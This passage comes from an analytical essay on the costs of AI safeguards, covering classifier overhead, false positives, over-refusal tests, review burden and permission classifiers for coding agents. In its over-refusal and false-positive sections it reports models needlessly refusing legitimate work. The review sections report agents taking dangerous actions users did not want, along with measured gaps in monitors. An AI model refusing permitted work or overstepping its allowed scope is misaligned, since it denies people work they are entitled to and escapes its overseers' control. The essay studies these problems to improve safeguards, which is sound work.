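On either scale, OpenAI's highest figure is not far below that for Anthropic's first classifiers. Even after the calculation, the figures aren't fully comparable, because they cover different things. OpenAI's is a maximum, and the company says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computing power, then adjusts as it learns about the risks. It covers safety reasoning in general, and Safety Reasoner also checks images and video while OpenAI's systems are generating them. OpenAI doesn't define "total compute" further. Amodei's figure is a share of cost, not of computing power, and concerns only biological weapons.

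Safety Reasoner also takes more computing power and time because it writes out its reasoning, whereas an ordinary classifier produces only a verdict. *Persona Guardrail*'s filter, for instance, writes a single token that means allow or block. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites earlier tests in which unrestricted reasoning made a filter take 170.7% longer than one that didn't reason. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the extra time to 34.9%. OpenAI reduces the computing power and time needed by using small, fast classifiers to find content on subjects such as biology or self-harm and running Safety Reasoner only on that content.

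Amodei gives a figure of about 5%, while Anthropic gives about 1% for its newest system. The size of the main model could explain the difference. If a probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku-sized classifier, the check adds about 5.5% to the computing power needed for a Haiku-sized main model, but only about 1.4% for a model four times the size. Anthropic's 1% applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models. Amodei may equally have had older classifiers in mind, since the essay doesn't name the models or the classifier version.

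### What a probe costs on real hardware

By operation count, probes add almost no work, but chips also take time to move data, start each calculation and wait for results. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the overhead of a probe at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the model it monitors, Beam, uses 23 billion for each token. By parameter count, the probe should therefore add less than 0.002% to the computation.

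The team ran Beam on four chips with 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of those chips, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on a separate fifth chip, output fell by only 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. But the company would then pay for 25% more chips, and output per chip would fall by about 20%. Several copies of the model might share one chip for the probe, which would lower that cost. The 4.8% figure is more useful for a company with no spare chips.

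When a safety check reads a model's activations, most of the overhead probably comes from the steps after the reading. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that the reading step alone, on a model with 7 billion parameters, added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for eight at once. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a filter built into the main model, traces much of the filter's delay to starting many small calculations on the chip, updating the filter's state one token at a time, and passing results between the chip and the rest of the computer. The designers reduced the delay by calculating a risk score only at selected points in the text and by preventing some of the waiting from holding up the main model.

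Overhead can be much higher when a filter scores every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds such a filter to a model with 8 billion parameters. The filter added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, which increased the time for a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12.4%. The percentages from these papers aren't directly comparable, because the models, chips and numbers of users all differ. But they show that an estimate of overhead based on the number of operations can be too low by a factor of a thousand or more.

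OpenAI also uses probes on its own staff's traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that begins with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The cascade formula extends to such a chain by counting the resources each later layer uses only for the share of traffic that reaches it. The last layer can therefore use a lot of resources per case and still be practical if few cases reach it.

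### Checks before, during and after an answer

How long a user waits depends on when a safety check runs and whether other steps must pause for it. A company can check the request before the model answers, the answer as the model writes it, or the finished text.

A check on the request adds its full running time to the delay if the model starts only after the check finishes. The company can avoid this by starting the model and the classifier together and holding back the answer until the classifier returns its result. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a small classifier working in parallel need not delay the first token, because it finishes processing the request before the larger model does. A cascade delays only the few requests that go to the second stage.

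*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for checking answers. Its average test answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the main model writes 50 tokens a second (a speed chosen here for illustration), the answer takes 3.2 seconds without checks.

| Arrangement | Total time | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer, then check it once | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
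| Stop the model after each chunk to check it | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |

A single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds to the total, but the user sees no text for more than three seconds. Pausing to check each chunk before writing the next shows the first text sooner but adds 16 waits. Checking each chunk while the model writes the next avoids nearly all of both delays.

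The overlap hides the delay only if each check finishes before the model has written the next chunk. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 200 milliseconds to write a chunk, which is ample time for a 36-millisecond check. At 500 tokens a second, a chunk takes 20 milliseconds, so the check falls another 16 milliseconds behind with each one. The check then raises the total time from 0.32 seconds to about 0.60, nearly doubling it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that when the model is faster than the filter, text reaches the user at roughly the filter's speed. A company that speeds up its main model may therefore have to speed up its filters too, or customers won't see much of the improvement.

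*HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested filters on a second chip alongside the main model. None delayed a 200-token answer, because each reached its verdict before the model finished. One filter, Llama Guard, still took up about 140 gigabytes of memory on the second chip. A comparison that reported only delay would show no overhead from that filter.

A company can also release the answer at once and check it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes uses Safety Reasoner this way to keep its products responsive while still being able to step in if it finds unsafe content. Checking afterwards can be acceptable where harm builds up over many exchanges and the company can still suspend the account. It is much less suitable where a single answer could do serious damage, or where an agent is about to delete files.

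### Slow checks and timeouts

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software from the company Wrynx that lets an operator choose between blocking and after-the-fact checks for each probe. A blocking probe can stop an answer, but the model waits for it. The delay it adds to each token is approximately

number of readings × (time to copy the activations + time to run the probe).

If a probe reads two layers for each token, and each reading takes half a millisecond to copy and one millisecond to score, the probe adds 3 milliseconds per token, or 1.5 seconds over a 500-token answer. Probes that run separately avoid this delay, but they can fall behind. By default, the software then discards the oldest waiting readings so that the model can continue, and the monitor misses part of the answer.

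An operator can also limit how long a blocking check may take, but must then decide what happens when time runs out. A system that "fails open" lets the answer continue unchecked, and one that "fails closed" stops it. Failing open keeps the service fast but reduces protection, while failing closed means that a slow computer can cause a refusal. Khatri recommends failing closed for safety checks where an unchecked answer would be worse than an incomplete one. A published catch rate may not hold in a busy service that fails open, because some harmful answers will pass unchecked.

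A slow check on one request can also delay other people's requests. Companies usually run requests through the model in batches to make better use of the chips. Khatri warns that in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, waiting for a blocking probe holds up every request in the batch. Testing one request at a time wouldn't reveal this delay.

Delay is a greater problem for agents, because a single task may involve dozens of checks, one after another. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of a slow check. A 20-step task then has about an 18% chance of at least one slow check (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 100-step task has about a 63% chance.

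A delay target that suits a chatbot may not suit an agent, because an agent's task can take many steps. *Persona Guardrail* set a target of 90% of calls to each filter finishing within 100 milliseconds, so that users would hardly notice the delay. Its filters met this target comfortably, but a filter that only just met it would take longer than 100 milliseconds on one call in ten, and 88% of 20-step tasks would then include at least one such call.

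Cascades have a similar effect. Anthropic's final system sends 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If each step of a task independently had the same chance of going there, about 68% of 20-step tasks would do so at least once. The real share would probably be lower, because suspicious steps tend to cluster in the same tasks. Those tasks would wait for the second stage repeatedly, so a biologist or security engineer doing legitimate work could face far more delay than average.

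## False positives and what happens to blocked requests

When harmful requests are rare, most requests that a safety check flags are harmless, as in the example of checks X and Y. How serious a false positive is depends on what the company does with the request. It might refuse to answer, switch to a weaker model, or let users prove that their work is legitimate.

### Bayes' rule and false alarms

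Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful. In words, this is the number of harmful exchanges flagged divided by the number of all exchanges flagged. In symbols, with H for harmful and F for flagged,

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | not H) × P(not H)].

P(H) is the base rate, P(F | H) is the recall, P(F | not H) is the false positive rate, and the result is the precision. For the invented check X, the sum is

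0.9 × 0.00001 / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.0038 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0024.

This matches the earlier count of 9 harmful exchanges among about 3,809 flagged. For Y the result is 1.6%.

If X caught all ten harmful exchanges instead of nine, its precision would rise only to 0.26%, while halving its false positive rate would roughly double its precision, to 0.47%. For half of its flags to be correct, X could wrongly flag only nine exchanges a day, so its false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 420.

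*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to software that detects network break-ins. People tend to overlook the base rate. If a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagines a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the false positive rate matters far more than recall.

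Axelsson also worried that a security officer who received 100 false alarms a day and two real ones would probably stop taking them seriously. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

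*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals before responding to an alarm, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. If a second check as accurate as X also flagged an exchange, and the two checks made their mistakes independently, the chance of harm would rise from 0.24% to about 36%. In practice the mistakes often coincide, since a virologist's ordinary questions may set off both checks, and do so again the next day. Waiting also doesn't help when a single answer could do serious damage.

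### Rates per request and per session

Small rates add up over a session, as they do over an agent's run. At Y's false positive rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 50 independent requests has a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰).

The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse in the case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted users. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Constitutional Classifiers++ had refused 0.05% of queries. These figures don't show that the new safeguards trigger a hundred times as often, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of queries.

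The real ratio could be much smaller. If every session had 50 requests, flags in 5% of sessions could mean that the system flagged anywhere from 0.1% of requests (one in each affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions). The announcement doesn't give the average length of a session, so outsiders can't convert the figure into a share of requests. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) adds that the figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions that false positives disrupt. The false positive rate itself remains unknown.

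### The safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate, because lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers "to trigger on a set of requests that we know are likely benign", which it calls a safety margin.

The margin allows for error in the classifier. If the threshold lay exactly where harmful requests begin, a harmful request that scored slightly too low would get through. With a margin, the score would have to be much further off for that to happen. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will also usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users. Later that month it added a classifier to close a gap that Amazon researchers had found, and said the new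 classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether a deliberate block counts as a false positive. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", while Anthropic's August post on biology counts very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. Under the system card's definition, a company could widen its margin, block more harmless requests and still report no increase in false positives. The card can therefore consistently report both a wider margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A full-cost comparison (one that counts running cost, delay, false positives, review and lost capability alongside harm prevented) should include harmless requests blocked on purpose as well as those blocked by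 mistake, because the customer's request is blocked either way.

### Refusals, fallbacks, retries and appeals

A plain refusal costs the company least at the time, because it doesn't have to produce an answer. The user loses the answer and whatever depended on it, which can be a lot when the user is another program. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found that a block appeared as an error message. It warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents.

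With a fallback, the system sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 launched with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Users are told when a switch happens. Anthropic calls this a "far better experience than an outright refusal". The company pays to run the second model, and the user gets the weaker model's answer. That answer may be just as good for an easy question, but people who chose the stronger model for a hard problem lose the extra capability they wanted.

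Users can also reword the request and try again. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a program that resembles a question about killing an animal. A programmer whose question was blocked would probably rephrase it and lose less than a minute, and the company would have to process the request a second time. Retries also distort the statistics. If the system blocks two attempts and allows the third, it logs two false positives and one success for a single question, but not the time the user lost.

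An appeal takes more work for both the user and the company. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter sent to a successful applicant in September, explains the process for users it has already vetted. They first check that they are using the approved account and that their work falls within the approval. They can then submit a form, and Anthropic's staff review the specific block. The letter gives no deadline for a reply. Much of the benefit goes to later users, because Anthropic uses the reports to refine its classifiers.

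A company can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's description of a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 against some kinds of AI development work. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Affected users would have received worse results without knowing why, and they couldn't have appealed. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company said this would cause more false positives, because a visible safeguard is easier to get round and has to cover more requests to be as effective.

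### The Cyber Verification Program

With verified access, users prove who they are and what they do before making requests, and the company then relaxes some safeguards for them. This suits cybersecurity because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Anthropic notes that scanning code for weaknesses is normal defensive work but may also be the first step in an attack.

Anthropic's scheme for security workers had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels that replaced it.

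| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks that test critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
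| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its programs' access keys for the model at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the program will require a stronger form of login and stop accepting long-lived keys.

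Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

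Waiting times for approval have varied. In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days, and an October version of the page gave seven. A security researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) had work blocked and received approval three hours after applying. The researcher thought the block was right but suspected that early approvals went to people with published work, conference talks or a firm with customers. A capable defender without such a public record might find the process harder.

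Some applicants still have to wait after a decision. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service, which takes about another week. Customers who use the Mythos models through other companies' cloud services wait about five more business days. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Most of the burden falls on applicants, who prepare the evidence, upgrade their security and, unless they already have an exemption, let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic pays for the reviews. Some defenders may not qualify. In October Anthropic listed possible reasons for rejecting an organisation, including its legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. According to both the September letter and the current page, approved users may still have legitimate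 work blocked.

### Over-refusal tests

One of the better filters in the 2025 tests in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* seems to have flagged about 15% of harmless prompts that look suspicious. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models on OR-Bench, a large collection of such prompts, and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. One model, Llama-3-8B, declined to help make a website because the site would feature "debatable content".

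The models that refused most weren't reliably safer. Across the 21 models, the correlation between needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests was only −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could lie between about −0.46 and 0.41, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate trade-off, but it suggests that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. Any single classifier still has the trade-off, because lowering its threshold can only add flags. A company can escape it by building a better classifier instead of moving the threshold.

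Models refuse realistic requests at high rates too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which teams defended computer systems. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for a safety-focused model, 10.2% for a leading general model and 6.6% for an open-source one. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The paper calls this vocabulary the main predictor of refusal. But if those two groups make up the whole set, only about 5% of requests contained such words and they account for roughly one refusal in eight, so teaching the models to ignore alarming words would leave most of the refusals in place.

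None of these percentages is an estimate of the false positive rate on everyday traffic. Most users rarely ask anything like the test prompts, while a few ask such questions all day.

### Who meets the blocks

Suppose the million daily exchanges in the invented example come from 50,000 users who each send 20 requests. Y wrongly flags about 500 of these requests, or 0.05%. If all of those flags fall on 500 security workers and biologists, each of them gets an average of one false positive a day, which is 5% of their requests. The other 49,500 users get none, so a satisfaction survey of all users would hardly show the problem.

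*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* found false positives concentrated in biology, chemistry and medicine. The test, run soon after the launch, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The system blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8, the comparison model, answered all 120.

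The overall rate of 36% means little, because a different choice of subjects would have changed it. With 15 questions per subject, a gap as large as the one between high-school biology and virology would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak support for the test's conclusion that the classifier fires more often on basic biology. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance, but it was largely intended, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August the company reported that a revised classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

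Security workers reported similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to Opus 4.8. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* described complaints from game developers that Claude wouldn't work on their own projects. These individual reports don't show how often this happens in either profession, but they fit the exam results, in which the subject of a question mattered more than how dangerous it was.

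A company can report how concentrated the affected requests are among organisations without identifying any of them, as Anthropic did for its hidden safeguard. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, an overall rate of 0.03% would mean the safeguard affected up to 30% of their requests.

### When a single miss could be catastrophic

Even a precision of 0.24% can be acceptable if the harm is large enough. Compared with Y, X wrongly flags about 3,300 more exchanges a day and catches one more harmful exchange. If the system blocks everything it flags, choosing X is worthwhile only if that harmful exchange would do more damage than 3,300 wrong blocks. A company would be unlikely to accept that many wrong blocks to stop one more insulting joke, but it might accept them to stop one more person from getting serious help with a biological weapon.

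*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic judged the model could give a malicious user significant help that wasn't available elsewhere. The company also thought such users could disguise their requests as normal research, which makes a narrow classifier risky. Legitimate work can also look dangerous. For example, captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. On that view, biologists sent to a weaker model were no worse off than before the launch, and everyone else gained.

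The argument is weaker where other models can do the same. Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' findings and confirmed that several less capable models could find the same software weaknesses. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic described the work as routine defence, but trained the new classifier to block the technique after the US government responded to the findings with export controls. Blocked attackers would have lost little by switching to another model, while defenders had more of their legitimate requests flagged as false positives.

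Critics reply that blocks push legitimate users towards less guarded models. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one with a simple fix before the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the Cyber Verification Program's identity check, waiting time and data retention, and turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. That model confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

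In this case the product became safer, but Anthropic lost some business and any chance to monitor the work. The case shows that some users switch, but not how many, or whether people with harmful aims switch more readily than others. A fallback probably keeps some users who would leave after a refusal. A company could estimate how many departures blocks cause by comparing users whose harmless requests scored just above the blocking threshold with users whose harmless requests scored just below it, and counting how many in each group stopped using the service over the next month. Finding out which models they moved to would take a survey.

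## Human review of flagged work

When a safeguard flags something, a company may want a person to look at it, either to lift a mistaken block or to investigate a real threat. The time this takes is the review burden:

review burden = flagged cases × minutes per case.

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each case in the invented example. X flags about 3,809 exchanges a day, so reviewing them all takes 3,809 × 5 / 60, or about 317 hours. Reviewing Y's 508 daily flags takes about 42 hours. X catches one more harmful exchange a day than Y, but its flags take about 275 more hours to review. With eight-hour shifts and no breaks, the company would need 40 reviewers for X and six for Y.

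If reviewers are scarce, a company may even find less harm with X than with Y. Suppose the checks raise alerts without blocking anything, and the company's ten reviewers can together read 960 cases a day. They can read everything Y flags and find all eight harmful exchanges. But X flags four times as many cases as they can read, so if they take cases in random order, they will find about two of the nine harmful exchanges.

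The five-minute figure is a guess, and the actual time depends on the work. A reviewer can judge a short answer in seconds but may need much longer for an agent's run, which can have hundreds of steps.

### *The Checking Problem*

How much a person must check depends partly on whether the system signals where it is likely to be wrong. Ahuja (2026) measured this in *The Checking Problem* for the kind of document work that financial firms do every day. The study concerns ordinary mistakes rather than harmful requests, but its reviewers would also have to decide what they can safely leave unread.

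Ahuja gave four models six tasks, such as extracting the terms of an investment fund or checking whether a closing balance matches a list of transactions. Each model did each task in three set-ups. In the plain one, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite the passage behind each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a self-check, in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected any errors. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of model, task and set-up three times, which produced 5,093 scored items.

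A demonstration was a poor guide to daily use. Of the 72 combinations, 57 could get one case entirely right in one run, but only 32 met a stricter standard of at least 99% accuracy over all runs and, where Ahuja could test for them, consistent output, genuine citations and a useful confidence signal.

Ahuja then estimated the share of items a reviewer would have to check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1% of all items. The reviewer starts with the items the model is least confident about and stops at a cut-off.

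| Set-up | Accuracy | Review needed, with hindsight | Review needed, in practice | Cases within the 1% limit | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

The hindsight figures use the cut-off that works best on errors the researcher has already seen. The practical figures set the cut-off on half of the cases and apply it to the other half, much as a company would use a trial period to prepare for later work. For the plain set-up, the hindsight figure understates the review burden by a factor of about 2.7. Without stated confidence, the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything and has to read it all. With citations and stated confidence, the factor is about 1.2.

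Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the review by helping reviewers decide where to look, but it did not make the models more accurate. The self-check cut the review a little further, to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up. Ahuja describes the self-check as the only set-up that failed to keep errors within the limit. By the paper's counts, however, it broke the limit in four cases out of 20, only one more than the set-up with citations and confidence. The 44% figure may also come from a cut-off that let too many errors through, since it is below the hindsight figure, which should be the minimum.

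The 49% figure also won't apply to every kind of work. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct output from incorrect, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Ahuja also counted the items to be reviewed, not the time needed to review them. A person can check an extracted fee or date against the document in moments, but if checking an item takes nearly as long as doing the work from scratch, reviewing half of the output may take more time than the tool saves.

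### Review budgets and the order of the queue

A review budget is the number of cases that people have time to check, often expressed as a share of all flagged cases. With a 5% budget, X's reviewers would read about 190 cases a day, which would take 16 hours instead of the 317 needed to read every flagged case. Their findings would depend on which cases they read.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that sorting flagged cases by the monitor's own score works badly for monitors of AI agents. In four pairings of a monitor with a set of agent runs, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs, and the scores of real and false alarms overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them.

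The method moves likely false alarms to the front of the queue so that reviewers can clear them first. It doesn't need labeled alarms. It starts from a small set of runs that people have verified as safe and that the monitor did not flag, and treats the alarms as an unsorted mixture of safe and unsafe runs. Because the monitor classified the verified runs correctly, they may look quite unlike the safe runs it flagged by mistake. To compensate, the method adjusts the verified runs to look more like runs near the monitor's alarm boundary. It also reduces the training pressure to rank plausible false alarms as unsafe. Separately trained rankers can still produce different orders, so the method trains a final ranker on the positions where they broadly agree, then refines its list using similarities between runs.

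At a 5% review budget, the method found 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA, the strongest of the eight earlier methods in the comparison. The absolute gain may be small, because the four pairings contain only 510 alarms. If the result comes from those same alarms, a 5% budget covers about 26 of them, and the improvement might mean finding 20 false alarms instead of 15. A reviewer who read 26 alarms at random would find about 13 false ones.

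The method reorders the alarms without removing any, so a company that reads all of them does the same amount of work. It saves time only if reviewers stop partway down the list, and then the company has to accept that some of the unread alarms may be real.

X's queue would need a different kind of ranking, one that puts the nine harmful exchanges first. More than 99.7% of its flags are false, so reviewers could pick any 190 cases and nearly all would be false alarms. Reversing Yan and colleagues' list might help, but a method that is good at finding the clearest false alarms isn't necessarily good at finding the few harmful exchanges.

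### Approval fatigue

These calculations assume that reviewers read the last case of the day as carefully as the first. A person who reads 96 flags a day would come across about one harmful exchange every four and a half working days with X, and about three every two days with Y. When nearly every flag is false, a reviewer who dismisses everything at a glance will nearly always be right, so careful reading almost never changes the decision. Axelsson worried about this in 2000 but had to rely on studies of industrial plants.

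Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

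To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

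Anthropic tested the same 1,053 commands on the classifier it wanted to use in place of most prompts, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so in this test, adding a person to every decision would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

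Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a specially built environment where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and people guarding their own code may take more care. Testers who click through prompts quickly will reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, which could explain part of the decline during sessions. Still, correcting for these problems would have to raise the 13.6% catch rate a lot before manual approval looked like a strong safeguard.

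Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans when asked whether to go ahead, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are more worth reading because they come up less often and users probably have opinions about them.

Fatigue also leads people to switch the safeguard off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely. A review process may therefore cover much less of the traffic than its designers expect.

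The example therefore needs a second formula, in which the number of harmful exchanges that people find is the number flagged multiplied by the share that reviewers recognise. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the harmful exchanges in X's long queue but all of those in Y's short one, they would find about seven a day for X and eight for Y, despite spending 275 more hours on X.

### How far AI reviewers can replace people

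Using an AI system as a first reviewer can greatly reduce the number of flagged actions that people have to review. Claude Code's classifier has a first stage that leans towards blocking and a second that reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its own staff and found that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two together wrongly flagged 0.4%. If people had to review those false alarms at five minutes each, the second stage would reduce their work from about 71 hours to a little over three.

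But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude did something dangerous that the user hadn't wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, so the classifier saves waiting time as well as the user's attention. Without the classifier, an agent that needs approval for a command at midnight may sit idle until morning.

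Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each setting and for what. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

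The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks, and Anthropic also used those attacks to improve it. An independent paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives that paper's main result.

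| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of Claude going too far | 52 | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The tests don't all cover the same version of the classifier, and the last one used cases chosen to be hard, so 81% shouldn't be read as an estimate for ordinary use. Across the tests, the classifier does well when the command itself is clearly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the project's shared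 history.

A person should make these decisions, because only the user (or a colleague) knows what the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but they were answering a stream of mostly pointless questions. If the classifier handles the routine commands, the company can ask users only about the actions that matter, and users may answer with the care they give to plans.

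Someone also has to check the AI reviewer. Reading a random sample of what it let through hardly works when harm is very rare. X misses one harmful exchange a day among roughly 996,000 that it doesn't flag. Staff would need 83 hours a day to read 1,000 of these, and would find a missed one about once every three years. Planting known dangerous cases in the traffic, as Anthropic did with its testers, measures the miss rate far faster and also works for human reviewers. But planted cases reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

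People must also check the answer keys they use to judge the AI. One answer key in Ahuja's study was wrong. It marked two models as mistaken when they were right, and a third model looked perfect because it had made the same error as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the problem only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

### Stored conversations and who reviews them

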